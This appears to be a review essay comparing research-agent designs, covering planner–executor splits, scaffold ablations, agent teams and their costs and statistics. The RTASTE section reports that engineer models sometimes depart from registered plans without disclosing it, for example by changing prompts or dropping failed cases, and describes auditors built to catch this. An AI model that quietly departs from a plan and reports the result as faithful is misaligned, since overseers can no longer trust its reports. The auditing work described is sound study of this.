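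The ratio of the two multipliers is 1.05, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.69 to 1.67. If the single agent takes 40 hours to reach a certain score, the split system would take an estimated 38 hours, with an interval of 24 to 58 hours.

The test therefore makes it unlikely that splitting the work halves or doubles efficiency, but it can't rule out a saving of 40% or a loss of 45%. Either would matter to someone paying for the processors. The interval also includes an effect as large as the difference between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.0, whose multiplier is about 1.5 times as large. Jaffe and Sherburn describe the two results as "statistically indistinguishable", but the test doesn't show that they are equal.

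Running the same eight tasks more times might not narrow the interval much. In the main results, most of the uncertainty came from differences between tasks, and a model's multipliers on two tasks often differed by orders of magnitude. If that also holds here, a more precise estimate would require more tasks. The split could also help on some tasks and hurt on others, which an average over all eight would hide.

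The unequal reasoning settings probably favoured the single agent, which coded at maximum effort while the Coder ran at high effort. If extra reasoning improves code, matching the settings would shift the result slightly towards the split design. It would probably also widen the cost gap, because a single agent at the lower setting would write fewer tokens. Unlike the split design, the single agent could read the scoring function and had no monitor to reject its experiments. The Researcher also ran in a simple ReAct scaffold instead of Claude Code.

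The split roughly doubled the model bill, from $101 to $190, without a measurable gain. Part of the $190 went on the monitors and the Liaison, which TasteVal needs for measurement but an ordinary planner–executor system could leave out. Processor time adds $100 to each design (40 hours at the $2.50 an hour that Jaffe and Sherburn assume), bringing the totals to $290 with the split and $201 without it. The split then costs about 44% more overall, and that percentage would shrink further on tasks that need more processors.

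The two systems reached similar scores in different ways. Both had the same number of processor hours, and the single agent's training runs were on average about a third as long as the planner's. The single agent could start a quick trial by editing a line of code, while the planner had to write a full description and wait for a report. The single agent was also slightly more likely to mistake noise in the validation score for improvement. It scored its work less often, but it had the validation data and the scoring function, so it may have measured many small changes for itself.

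In this test, any loss of detail at the hand-offs was either small or offset by some benefit of the split. TasteVal's strict rules may partly explain this, because the Coder can't guess at missing details. The rules also stop the Coder from pointing out promising results or suggesting fixes, which executors in other systems may do, so a looser split might do better or worse.

The comparison covers only Opus 4.8 as both planner and executor. Opus 5.5 reached 2.3 with the older Opus 4.8 writing the code, and Jaffe and Sherburn didn't test Opus 5.5 alone.

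### Did the engineer build what the plan described?

A planner that never sees the code depends on the executor to follow its plan. In *RTASTE*, Kanke (2026) had auditors check whether the plan was followed in 412 experiments. Six models each read seven recent papers on language processing and proposed five small experiments per paper, working once as a single researcher and once as a team.

Each proposal is a written registration containing a hypothesis, a method and a threshold that one measured number has to pass. A separate engineer model, either Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.1 Sol, receives the paper, its code and one registration, and has up to 45 minutes on a machine with one A100 GPU. If it can't follow part of the plan as written, it must make the smallest change that keeps the question the same and report the change in its notes. In the same situation, TasteVal's Coder would have to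 stop and mark the experiment as failed.

The scaffold then deletes the engineer's results and runs the evaluation again on a fresh machine. In 403 of the 407 experiments where both runs produced a number, the two results fell on the same side of the threshold. The engineers therefore rarely reported a result that their code couldn't reproduce. But reproducible code can still test the wrong thing, so three auditor models compare the code with the registration.

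The auditors list every departure from the plan, whether or not the engineer admitted it, and judge whether each one could have changed the result. An experiment is unfaithful if at least one departure plausibly changed the reported number or the question. Such departures include using a different prompt and dropping failed cases under a rule that wasn't in the plan. Enlarging a model's context window to fit the planned inputs is acceptable. Unlike AIM's auditor, which rewrites an idea to match the code, these auditors only record their judgments.

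Kanke doesn't report how many departures the auditors found, or how many of those could have changed a result. The closest figure combines faithfulness with validity, which requires that the number come from real data without leaks or serious errors. The auditors judged 369 of the 412 experiments both faithful and valid. The other 43, about 10%, failed at least one of the two tests, so 10% is a rough upper limit on the share judged unfaithful by majority vote.

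The choice of engineer seems to matter a lot. The auditors rejected 18% of the experiments that Claude Opus 5.5 implemented and 3% of those that GPT-6.1 Sol implemented. Kanke alternated the engineers between papers, which should have given them similar work, but both models also served as auditors, so each reviewed some of its own code.

The auditors often disagreed about faithfulness. Kanke measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The three pairs of auditors scored 0.32, 0.30 and 0.09 on faithfulness, and between 0.44 and 0.66 on validity. Kappa can be low even when auditors usually agree, if problems are rare. If two auditors each flag 10% of experiments at random, they agree 82% of the time, but kappa is 0. They mostly flag different experiments, so the verdict on any one experiment is unreliable.

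A small check gave a better result. Another model planted one defect in each of ten copied experiments, and a majority of the auditors flagged eight of the copies and none of the originals. Planted defects may be easier to spot than the subtle changes an engineer makes under time pressure.

Even with these doubts, the failure rate is lower than the mismatch rates Meng and colleagues found for most of the systems they examined. Kanke's experiments were short and came with detailed instructions, so they were easier to follow than an open-ended research idea.

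### How much the planner knows beyond its plan

If a written plan leaves out important information, its author should predict the result better than a reader can. Kanke tested this by asking each planner for the probability that each experiment would pass its threshold. A fresh copy of the same model also estimated these probabilities, but it saw only the paper and the registrations, not the literature search, the code or the planner's reasoning.

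The planner predicted results hardly any better than the fresh copy. Its Brier score was 0.192. This score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the experiment passed, 0 if not), so lower is better. The fresh copy's score was 0.006 higher on average, and the confidence interval for the difference included zero. Forecasts that used only the overall pass rate scored 0.240, so both the planner and the fresh copy had some ability to predict results.

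This suggests that the registrations kept most of the information that helped with prediction. However, Kanke notes that each one had to be complete enough for a separate engineer, which may partly explain the result. A short, informal instruction might have left out much more. The test also covers only what the planner knew before the experiment, whereas the detail about the blurred spots in the leaf example emerged while the code was running.

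The planners were not clearly good at choosing among their own ideas. The experiment they ranked first was the auditors' favourite in 38% of cases, compared with 20% for a random pick, but taking the experiment they wrote down first worked about as well. The planners tended to write obvious ideas first and then rank them all in roughly the order they had written them.

Kanke also divided the planning among a team of four copies of a model. Two drafted experiments independently, a third criticised them, and a fourth picked and revised the final five. Out of five experiments, teams produced 0.71 more that were sound, valuable and new than single researchers did, with an interval of −0.10 to 1.52. Five experiments, including the engineer's work, cost $23.93 with a team and $15.31 with a single researcher. For every $100, single researchers produced 13 sound, valuable and new experiments and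 teams produced 11.

The two smallest models gained the most from working in a team. GPT-6 Luna went from 0.71 good experiments out of five when working alone to 2.00 in a team, at slightly lower cost, and Muse Spark 1.3 went from 0.14 to 1.00. Claude Opus 5.5 did about as well alone (3.33) as in a team (3.14). Each arrangement ran only once per paper, so the figures for individual models are rough. Still, a second draft and a critic seem to help most when a model's first draft is poor.

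## Whether a strong coding agent still needs a research scaffold

TasteVal's matched test removed only the division of labour between planner and coder. In *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, a team from Apple and EPFL also removed nearly everything else, including the search tree, the drafting and debugging prompts and the extra agents, leaving one long session of an ordinary coding agent. With strong backbone models, none of the published scaffolds they tested did significantly better than that single session.

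Early scaffolds such as AIDE had to run the code and record the scores because the model could only return text. A coding agent does both itself within one session, so much of the older scaffolding may now be redundant.

### Adding one layer at a time

The team rebuilt the common parts of research scaffolds in a single codebase, so that each comparison changed only one part. Each run used one A100 GPU, and most used GLM 5.2 as the backbone model. The first tests covered 29 MLE-bench competitions, mostly of medium difficulty.

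The study first compared a chat version with a coding environment. In the chat version, the model received a description of the data and replied with a complete script, and the scaffold returned any errors until the script worked. In the coding environment, the same model could open files, run commands and try small tests before its one full training run. Both versions had six hours. The coding environment made a larger difference than anything else in the study. GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3 gained the most, but even Gemma 4 31B, a much smaller model, improved.

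Next, the team chained six-hour sessions over 24 hours. Each session left its code, its score and a written account of its design, and a fixed rule determined which earlier program the next session started from. One of the rules, UCB1, balances scores against exploration, as AIRA's tree search does. Finally, they dropped the rules and let one agent, which they call Malena, work for the full 24 hours. The scaffold only prompted it to continue whenever it stopped and provided tools for registering submissions, checking the time and hardware, and running jobs in the background.

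| Where the next attempt starts | Percentile | Medal rate compared with Malena (95% interval) | Percentile points lost by submitting the wrong program |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent decides (Malena) | 69.3 | – | 1.9 |
| UCB1 | 66.9 | −6.6 (−12.9 to −0.4) | 4.0 |
| Best program so far | 66.2 | −6.6 (−12.8 to −0.5) | 2.8 |
| Latest program | 64.7 | −7.7 (−14.8 to −1.1) | 2.2 |
| From scratch every time | 64.2 | −11.9 (−18.6 to −5.6) | 6.8 |

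The differences among the four rules could all be due to chance, which agrees with AIRA's finding that the search policy matters little. Malena won significantly more medals than any of the four.

Part of the single session's advantage came from choosing its final submission well. The team suspects this is because one session tends to keep the same validation split, while separate sessions each design their own, so their scores aren't comparable. AIRA_2 gained a lot from fixing the split and hiding the answers, but here a hidden split made no clear difference to independent sessions (61.6 against 62.6 percentile points after 12 hours). A likely reason is that a misleading score in an independent session affects only the final choice, while in AIRA_2 it also affects which programs the search builds on.

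The multi-agent tests used 14 competitions, chosen to be too hard for Gemma 4 31B but within reach of Kimi K3:

| Arrangement | Medal rate | Compared with one agent (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 55.7% | – |
| One agent, encouraged to delegate to helpers | 45.2% | −10.5 (−22.0 to +1.0) |
| Three independent agents sharing the processor | 52.4% | −3.3 (−14.9 to +8.2) |
| Three agents that also send each other messages | 33.3% | −22.4 (−33.7 to −10.8) |

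The team treats delegation as its planner–executor condition. This is a loose version because the main agent kept all its tools and could still write the code itself. Messages between agents clearly hurt performance. Interruptions may be part of the reason, since automatic time reminders also lowered a single agent's medal rate on the 29 competitions from 59.4% to 48.9%.

### What the tests could have missed

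The study concludes that the coding environment matters most and that no further intervention gives a statistically significant gain. However, letting the agent run its own search did raise the medal rate, though this change removed parts of the scaffold. In the six-hour sessions, a bundle of six additions, including a search tool for pretrained models, stricter validation rules and encouragement to delegate, also raised the medal rate by 5.0 points (1.5 to 8.4).

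Even Malena depends on a little scaffolding. Its medal rate fell by 8.9 points (1.7 to 15.9) without its tools for checking the time and hardware and running background jobs. Removing only the background-job tools made no clear difference, so the agent seems to need help keeping track of time.

The larger problem is that these tests could easily miss a moderate gain. The intervals for medal rates extend about 6 points either way on the 29 competitions and about 11 on the 14. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true 5-point gain, the team would have needed roughly three times as many runs on the 29 competitions and eleven times as many on the 14. It had the resources for only three or four 24-hour runs per competition, and it acknowledges the lack of statistical power.

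These tests don't settle whether delegation helps. In the 24-hour test, the interval makes a gain of more than one point unlikely. But delegation was 4.0 points ahead (−6.0 to 14.4) in a 12-hour test on the same competitions, and 2.4 points ahead (−1.2 to 6.0) in the six-hour sessions.

The intervals are probably also too narrow. The team calculated them by resampling its runs, which understates the uncertainty by 13 to 18% when there are three or four runs per competition. Correcting for that would make Malena's lead over UCB1 and over the best-program rule inconclusive. The calculation also treats the set of competitions as fixed, so it doesn't account for how much the results might change on other tasks.

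### The plain agent against four published scaffolds

The team then compared Malena with four complete systems, using the same backbones, hardware and 24-hour limit. MLEvolve runs a tree search in which each step is a single model call. AiScientist has a main agent that calls on subagents and keeps its records in files. The others are Arbor, with its coordinator and executors, and ScienceFlow, with its parallel workers. These are the medal rates on 30 competitions, including the repaired ones:

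| Backbone | Malena | Arbor | AiScientist | MLEvolve | ScienceFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 60.0% | 60.0% | 52.2% | 50.0% | – |
| GLM 5.2 | 62.5% | 45.8% | 47.1% | 39.2% | 24.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 44.4% | 50.0% | 45.6% | 26.7% | 34.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 17.8% | – | 20.0% | 22.2% | – |

Gemma is the weakest of the four backbones and the only one with which a scaffold significantly beat the plain agent. The MLEvolve scaffold's average percentile was 10.5 points higher than that of Malena, the plain agent (interval 6.4 to 14.7), although the difference in medals could be due to chance. The team concludes that weaker models still benefit from a hand-designed workflow.

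The Arbor column is the most relevant to whether splitting the work helps, because Arbor is a true planner–executor design. Malena led Arbor by 16.7 points with GLM 5.2 (10.0 to 22.5), tied with Kimi K3 (−5.6 to 5.6), and trailed by 5.6 with DeepSeek V4 Flash (−2.2 to 13.3). These results don't fit the idea that better models simply make scaffolds less useful, because the plain agent's lead should then have been largest with Kimi K3, the strongest of these models on NatureBench. The team had run most of its tests of Malena's parts on GLM 5.2, so Malena's prompts and tools may suit that model particularly well.

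Some of the gaps come more from choosing a submission than from finding good programs. With Kimi K3, MLEvolve trailed Malena by 10 points. If each had submitted its program with the best test score, the gap would have been 2.3 points.

A scaffold's settings can matter even more. With DeepSeek V4 Flash at its maximum reasoning setting, MLEvolve won no medals in ten competitions. At the medium setting, it won medals in 25% of runs, because shorter replies let it try 63 programs per run instead of 18. The team used the medium setting in the main comparison and also fixed bugs that stopped MLEvolve and ScienceFlow from working with GLM 5.2. Its checks of Arbor's settings were too small to be informative; in one, the interval around Arbor's usual medal rate ran from 0 to 100%.

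The results were similar on NatureBench, where agents try to beat published results from journals in the Nature family. The test used 40 tasks with an eight-hour limit, and an attempt succeeded if it beat the published result by more than about 10%. With GLM 5.2, Malena succeeded on 21.7% of tasks, AiScientist on 17.5% and MLEvolve on 10.8%. With Kimi K3, the figures were 26.7%, 27.1% and 11.7%. Agents could check their score as often as they liked, and only the best score counted. MLEvolve checked about half as often as the other two, so it had fewer chances to get a high score.

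The single session did cost more in tokens. With GLM 5.2, a Malena run cost about $12.12 and an AiScientist run $1.95, mainly because Malena's context grew throughout the run and the model reprocessed it at every step. The estimate assumes a 90% discount for reprocessed text. But renting the processor for 24 hours costs between $24 and $85, so Malena's total cost was only 12 to 39% higher. In TasteVal, the split design cost more.

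### How the plain agent searches

To see what Malena does without a search policy, the team recorded its code at intervals and had a language model label the techniques in it. Malena typically built one general program early and spent the rest of the run improving its parts. In a competition to identify individual whales from photographs, it settled on its design by the 17th of 80 recorded versions. The later 63 swapped in different networks, increased the image size, adjusted the threshold for declaring a whale new or combined several models.

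This lets the agent reuse its trained models and data-loading code, but it also makes some of its conclusions doubtful. In a tweet-sentiment competition, Malena changed the extra training labels and also trained for four passes through the data instead of three. The agent recorded an improvement when the validation score rose from 0.7199 to 0.7212, but it could not tell which change had caused the rise or whether so small a rise was real. AIDE's rule of one change at a time is meant to prevent the first problem.

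Malena, like MLEvolve, tended to use techniques that few other runs had used. In one competition, Malena runs with two different backbones independently started training on their own predictions for the unlabelled test images, which no AiScientist or MLEvolve run did. The team takes this as a sign that a capable model can explore without instructions from a scaffold.

Unusual techniques are not necessarily better, however. *FML-bench* compared six agents that all used GPT-5.4 and shared one code editor, so they differed only in how they decided what to try. Across 324 runs of 100 steps each, final improvement had almost no correlation with the number of distinct kinds of solution an agent tried (0.01) or the number of tokens it used. Agents did slightly better if they moved further from the starting code (0.12) and if their changes were concentrated in a few directions (0.14). The strongest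 correlation (0.78) was with the agent's best validation improvement so far, averaged over the run. That average is high when gains come early, but it also partly overlaps with the final improvement. The next strongest correlation was with an early first improvement (0.29).

These correlations are less informative than they look, because they pool 18 tasks of very different difficulty. On a task about making a model forget certain data, every agent averaged an improvement of at least 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1. On one image-classification task, no agent averaged more than 0.014. Easy tasks produce early, large improvements whatever the agent does. The two exploration results are also too weak to remain significant after correcting for the 12 measures tested. The analysis found no link with variety or tokens, so it doesn't support the idea that a scaffold should force an agent to try more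 kinds of solution.

The first argument for splitting the work was that it keeps the planner's context short, and the Apple and EPFL team tested the effect of context length. They cut Malena's context from a million tokens to 64,000 on ten of the harder competitions. The agent had to summarise its history about ten times per run, losing roughly three-quarters of the text each time. Its medal rate fell from 57.5% to 50.0%, but with 40 runs on each side, the difference could be chance. A long context may help, but the agent could still work from summaries of its history.

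### Sampling without a search policy

Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, reached a similar conclusion with an older kind of system, in which the model writes whole programs and the scaffold runs them. They tested two simple methods, neither of which uses scores to choose which programs to build on. The first asks the model for many independent programs and keeps the best. The second asks for a batch, shows the model a few programs drawn at random from those that ran, and asks for another batch.

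On ten Kaggle competitions, with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 24 hours, the batch method beat AIDE in six, and each method won five medals. If the two were equally good, the batch method would still win six or more 38% of the time, so this is evidence that they are about level. Independent sampling beat AIDE only twice. The Apple and EPFL team also got its lowest percentile from starting afresh every time, so earlier programs seem to help the model even when nobody has picked out the good ones.

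Almost none of the first drafts ran without errors, so both methods needed one piece of scaffolding. Gideoni and colleagues added a loop that returned the error messages to the model until the program worked, which a coding agent does on its own.

Gideoni and colleagues also found that details outside the search can matter more than the search itself. On a problem about packing circles into a square, the evolutionary system ShinkaEvolve matched its best known result in all three runs with a prompt full of expert hints, but in only one of three without them. If only one system in a comparison gets such hints, readers could wrongly credit its search for the improvement. On another mathematical problem, earlier searches had lowered a bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. When Gideoni and colleagues rewrote the problem to allow a wider class of functions, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods all reached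 0.3482.

### Large gaps on the same backbone

*MARS* (Chen, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for elaborate scaffolds. In its system, an idea agent writes a plan in words, a modular agent breaks the plan into files, and a coding agent writes and tests each file before joining them. On MLE-bench Lite, the system's best programs averaged about 1,100 lines in seven files, compared with 475 lines in one file without this division of work.

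MARS also takes running time into account. Its tree search gives each program the reward

*R* = *G* × (*t*/*L*)^(−0.07),

where *G* is the program's score rescaled from 0 to 1, *t* is its running time and *L* is the time limit. A program that needs a quarter of the limit gets a reward about 10% higher than an equally accurate one that needs all of it. After each experiment, one agent extracts the findings from the logs. Another compares the program with the previous best and writes down what changed, what effect it had and a general rule for later attempts. The system keeps the 30 most recent lessons.

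Chen and colleagues ran MARS, AIDE and AIRA on all 75 competitions with the same models, hardware and 24-hour limit, three times each:

| Backbone | AIDE | AIRA | MARS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.1% | 24.4% | 43.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 32.4% | 37.8% | 56.0% |

The gaps are many times the standard errors, which are at most 2.5 points. A larger token budget doesn't explain them either. A four-hour version of MARS won medals in 28.4% of competitions for $9.60, while AIRA reached 24.4% in 24 hours for $39.00. MARS's lead over AIRA also barely changed as the backbone improved, from 18.7 points with the older Gemini model to 18.2 with the newer one.

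These results are compatible with the Apple and EPFL study, because the two compare different things. AIDE and AIRA write or revise a program in a single model call. MARS tests each file as it goes and allows up to ten repairs after a failure. It therefore supplies some of what a coding agent gets from its environment, which had the largest effect in the Apple and EPFL study. Chen and colleagues also found that removing the memory of lessons sharply lowered the medal rate on MLE-bench Lite. An agent in one long session already has its earlier results in its context and may need no separate memory. MARS was not one of the four scaffolds compared with Malena, so it is unclear how it would compare with a strong plain agent.

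The kind of task probably matters as well. In its developers' comparison with Claude Code, Arbor had a large lead on web-search questions and a very small one on training language models. In *FML-bench*, greedy search fell behind where improvements were rare, and a plain agent that keeps refining one program may have the same problem. Kaggle competitions suit such an agent better because they reward a steady series of small improvements.

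The systems also had different compute budgets. Malena, which was tested only on a single processor, improved quickly for the first five to ten hours and then only in occasional jumps. Running three agents on that processor brought no gain, but AIRA_2's eight workers, each with its own processor, did gain from a shared population. The case against scaffolds is therefore weaker for a builder with many processors, who needs some way to coordinate the work.

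### Training in place of scaffolding

The Apple and EPFL team hypothesizes that its results reflect a change in how language models are trained. Companies increasingly train models inside coding environments and reward them for planning, running code and recovering from errors over many steps. Scaffolds used to do these jobs, so the training may have made them redundant. The main evidence comes from the DeepSeek V4 models. The preview releases did about as well in the chat version as with a coding environment. The final releases, which had much more of this training, did clearly better with the coding environment. They may also have improved in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the training.

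In *MLExpert*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of training more directly by keeping the scaffold fixed and changing the model. They started from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a fairly small model that won medals in 37.9% of the MLE-bench Lite competitions. Training on general coding and tool use raised this to 47.0%. Training on successful runs by stronger models, mostly GLM-5.2, raised it to 62.1%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 72.7%. They removed any training tasks that overlapped with the benchmark.

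Because one experiment depends on many earlier decisions and can take hours, the reinforcement learning method gives the same reward to every decision the model made between one experimental result and the next. An error caused by the model earns −1, a bronze or silver medal about 1, and a gold medal about 2. The reward then goes up or down by 0.2 depending on whether the score beat the previous one. Two methods that are more standard and reward a whole run at once reached 56.1% and 60.6%, both below the model they started from.

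Du and colleagues also ran the models in general-purpose coding programs, either Claude Code or Codex:

| Model | MLExpert's own scaffold | Claude Code or Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B (untrained) | 37.9% | 42.4% |
| Ornith-1.5-35B-A3B | 39.4% | 47.0% |
| Nex-N2.5-mini | 47.0% | 36.4% |
| MiniMax M3 | 68.2% | 54.5% |
| GLM-5.3 | 72.7% | 77.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 72.7% | 72.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 72.7% | 68.2% |
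| GPT-5.6 Sol | 77.3% | 72.7% |
| MLExpert (trained) | 72.7% | 69.7% |

The dedicated scaffold did better with five models and worse with three, and its average lead was about two points. The five larger models have only one run in each column, so a difference of 4.5 points corresponds to a single competition. The figures for Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol in the last column come from another team's paper.

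Training mattered far more than the choice between these scaffolds, adding 35 points in one and 27 in the other. But this is weaker evidence that training replaces scaffolding, because the untrained model did no better in the dedicated scaffold either. That scaffold is also quite close to a plain agent. It stores every program in a tree, but the model decides which program to return to, and only some of the analysis goes to a subagent with its own context.

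A workflow built by hand or by machine can still help a weak model a great deal. Du and colleagues had MLExpert design a scaffold for GPT-4.1-nano, a small, old model, to solve problems from AIME, a mathematics competition for school students. On competition years not used in the design, accuracy rose from 20.0% with a single call to 43.7% with an average of 8.4 calls per problem. Taking the most common of five answers reached only 24.8%. Gideoni and colleagues, however, had found that scaffolds designed by their search methods for the same model did worse than a simple vote. They traced this to testing on small sets of problems, where noisy scores led the search to pick scaffolds that had done well by luck. When they retested the most promising candidates more times before choosing, they found one that did about as well as a vote among ten answers.

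## Which kinds of task can be divided: two studies of agent teams

Arbor's lead over Claude Code was much larger on web-search questions than on training language models. Dividing the work may therefore suit some kinds of task better than others, and two studies of agent teams try to predict which. *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compared teams with single agents on six benchmarks. *When to Use Subagents* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined how the steps within a run depend on one another. Neither study included open-ended machine-learning research, so applying their findings to it is inference.

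### Four kinds of team against one agent

Kim and colleagues ran 260 combinations of a model, a benchmark and a way of organising the work. The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the strongest were of the GPT-5 generation, so all of them are well behind current ones. The preprint of the study, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), describes the arrangements in detail:

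| Arrangement | How it works |
|---|---|
| Single agent | One agent does everything in one context |
| Independent | Three agents work without communicating, and a last step joins their answers without comparing them |
| Centralised | An orchestrator divides the task among three agents, checks their reports and can send them back to work |
| Decentralised | Three agents work in parallel and debate their findings over three rounds |
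| Hybrid | An orchestrator directs the agents, which can also message one another |

The centralised team is the closest to a planner–executor design, although its orchestrator splits one task into parts and doesn't choose a series of experiments. These are the average success rates, with the change relative to the single agent in brackets:

| Benchmark | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
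| Finance Agent (questions about companies) | 34.9% | Centralised, 63.1% (+81%) | Independent, about 55% (+57%) |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | Decentralised, 34.7% (+9%) | Independent, about 21% (−35%) |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | Decentralised, 66.4% (+6%) | Independent, about 56% (−11%) |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | Independent, 35.0% (+2%) | Centralised, 27.8% (−19%) |
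| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 52.2% | Hybrid, 51.1% (−2%) | Independent, 44.4% (−15%) |
| PlanCraft (crafting objects in Minecraft) | 56.8% | Hybrid, 34.6% (−39%) | Independent, 17.0% (−70%) |

The average change across all teams and benchmarks was −0.3%, but adding agents made a very large difference on particular tasks.

The runs help explain the two extremes. When a team answers a question about a merger, one agent can read the news, another can read the company's official filings, and a third can assess the effect on its operations. Each returns a few findings, which the orchestrator combines. A single agent has to follow these leads one after another and often covers them thinly. In Minecraft, a single agent makes a stone wall by looking up the recipe, placing the stone and crafting the wall. A centralised team assigned the recipe lookup to one agent, an inventory check to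 another and the crafting to a third. The lookup is instantaneous and every agent can already see the inventory, so only the third agent had real work to do.

### Unequal budgets

Kim and colleagues held the prompts and tools constant and tried to hold computing constant too. The preprint gives an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt for every arrangement, but other figures in it are hard to reconcile with that. A single agent took 7.2 turns on average, a centralised team 27.7 and a hybrid team 44.3. The single agent and the centralised team had nearly the same overall success rate, but the single agent had 3.1 times as many successes per 1,000 tokens, which implies that the centralised team used about three times as many tokens.

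If so, some of the gain on financial questions may come from extra computing. The losses in Minecraft are more convincing, because the teams did worse despite the extra turns. *PACE* (2026), a paper about separating the effects of coordination and computing, likewise says that a comparison can show that teams fail only if the single agent had no more computing than the team, and can credit a gain to teamwork only if the single agent had at least as much.

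A single agent tends to do better than a team when both have the same budget. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) cites an experiment by Tran and Kiela that fixed the budget for reasoning. One agent was best or tied for best at every budget except the smallest.

### The 45% threshold

Kim and colleagues fitted a regression, a formula that predicts the success rate of each combination from 19 quantities. They include the model's general ability, the number of tools, the number of agents, the single agent's success rate and measures of how much the agents communicate. Two terms produce the best-known result:

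(0.040 − 0.236*P*) × *A*.

*P* is the single agent's success rate and *A* is the logarithm of one plus the number of agents, both on a scale where 0 is the average and 1 is one standard deviation above it. If *P* is −1, the bracket is 0.276 and adding agents raises the predicted score; if *P* is 1, the bracket is −0.196 and adding agents lowers it. The sign changes at *P* = 0.040/0.236 = 0.17, which Kim and colleagues convert to a success rate of about 45%. Above that rate, they expect additional agents to lower performance, because the single agent leaves little to improve and coordination still adds overhead.

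The 45% figure is very rough. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.040 coefficient runs from −0.074 to 0.155. Even if the other coefficient were exactly right, the crossing point could lie anywhere from 0.3 standard deviations below the average to 0.7 above it. The calculation also leaves out the formula's terms for communication and duplicated work, which change with team size too.

The statistical support is weaker than 260 combinations would suggest, because they come from only six benchmarks and results on the same benchmark tend to be correlated. After Kim and colleagues corrected for this, the term that combines *P* with the number of agents was no longer significant (*p* = 0.105), as *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* also points out. The term for *P* alone remained significant (*p* = 0.004), and the preprint treats this as confirmation of the threshold.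 But that term shows only that teams also do well on tasks that are easy for a single agent. The published article more cautiously calls the threshold a practical selection rule, not a universal principle.

Kim and colleagues report that the rule was right in 94% of cases on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. The preprint's scores for each model reproduce that rate if a team counts as helping whenever the best of the four beats the single agent. This is a generous test of teams. If all five arrangements were equally good, the best of the four teams would still come out ahead up to four times in five by luck. Comparing the single agent with the average of the four teams is stricter:

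| Single agent's score | Cases | Best team ahead | Average team ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 45% | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| 45% or higher | 9 | 1 | 0 |

In the lower row, teams rarely helped a model that was already doing well. This is strong evidence, even though each score comes from only 20 tasks and has a margin of error of about 20 points. The upper row is much weaker evidence, so the rule is a better guide to when not to add agents than to when to add them.

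*PACE* also points out that a success rate can't exceed 100%, so the same improvement looks smaller when the starting point is high. On the financial questions, the centralised team multiplied the odds of success by about 3.2. The same multiplication would take an agent from 80% to only 93%, a gain of 13 points compared with 28 on the financial questions. This effect could create the appearance of a threshold above which teams gain little, but it can't explain why strong models did worse in teams on software repairs.

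### How far the formula predicts

The formula explains about 37% of the variation in scores (a cross-validated *R*² of 0.373). An earlier summary by Kim and Liu (2026), in *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, gave 0.513 for 180 combinations on four benchmarks, so the fit became much worse when the researchers added software repairs and command-line tasks. A simpler formula with only the model's ability, the number of tools and the number of agents reaches 0.360, so the measures of coordination add very little.

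Kim and colleagues also report that the formula correctly predicts the best arrangement for 87% of combinations it wasn't fitted to. Those combinations came from the same six benchmarks, and the formula predicted success rates poorly on a benchmark that wasn't used to fit it. When the researchers tried three newer models on web research, the formula predicted that the hybrid team would be best for all three, but it never was. The formula is even less reliable for machine-learning research, which differs from all six benchmarks.

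Kim and Liu also warn in their summary that independent teams amplify errors 17.2-fold, compared with 4.4-fold for centralised teams. These figures are estimates of the extra work that errors cause, based on the tokens in the agents' records. Teams failed on only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as the single agent.

A side experiment on web research tested whether the orchestrator or the workers in a centralised team should use the stronger model. With models from all three companies, accuracy was two to five points higher when the workers used the strong model and the orchestrator used the weak one. Those gaps are small for 100 questions, but they contrast with TasteVal, where changing the planner's model had a very large effect. This may be because the workers make most of the important decisions in web research.

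### Where a run can be cut

Success rates don't explain why teams lose in Minecraft and win on financial questions, so Yuan and colleagues examine the structure of each run. They draw the run as a graph, with a point for every step and an arrow from step *i* to a later step *t* if *t* depends on *i*. Step *t* depends on step *i* if removing *i* from the agent's history would make its action at *t* clearly worse.

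Yuan and colleagues call an arrow a bridge edge if it is the only connection between two parts of the graph. Suppose an agent spends 20 steps cleaning the leaf photographs and then 30 steps training networks on them. If training needs only the name of the folder with the cleaned files from the first part, a single arrow joins the two parts, and a second agent could do the training after reading one line. If training also depends on how an earlier step cropped the photographs, two arrows join the parts and neither is a bridge.

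Yuan and colleagues also calculate what such a cut saves. The context cost of a run of *T* steps, meaning all the text that the model rereads, is

*C* = Σₜ Σ_{*i*<*t*} *c*(*x*ᵢ),

where *c*(*x*ᵢ) is the number of tokens in step *i*. For 100 steps of 1,000 tokens each, this comes to

1,000 × (0 + 1 + … + 99) = 4.95 million tokens.

If two agents split the run in half at a bridge, each rereads 1,000 × (0 + 1 + … + 49) = 1.225 million tokens. The second agent also needs the one step that crosses the bridge and keeps it in its context for up to 50 steps, which adds at most 50,000 tokens. The total is at most 2.5 million, about half the original. Yuan and colleagues prove that cutting at a bridge never increases the number of tokens reread, provided the agents take the same steps as before and somebody knows in advance where the bridges are.

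Choosing which of the first agent's steps to pass on to the second is harder than saving tokens. By the same arithmetic, each additional step the second agent needs adds 50,000 tokens, so passing on ten steps would still bring the total to only 2.95 million.

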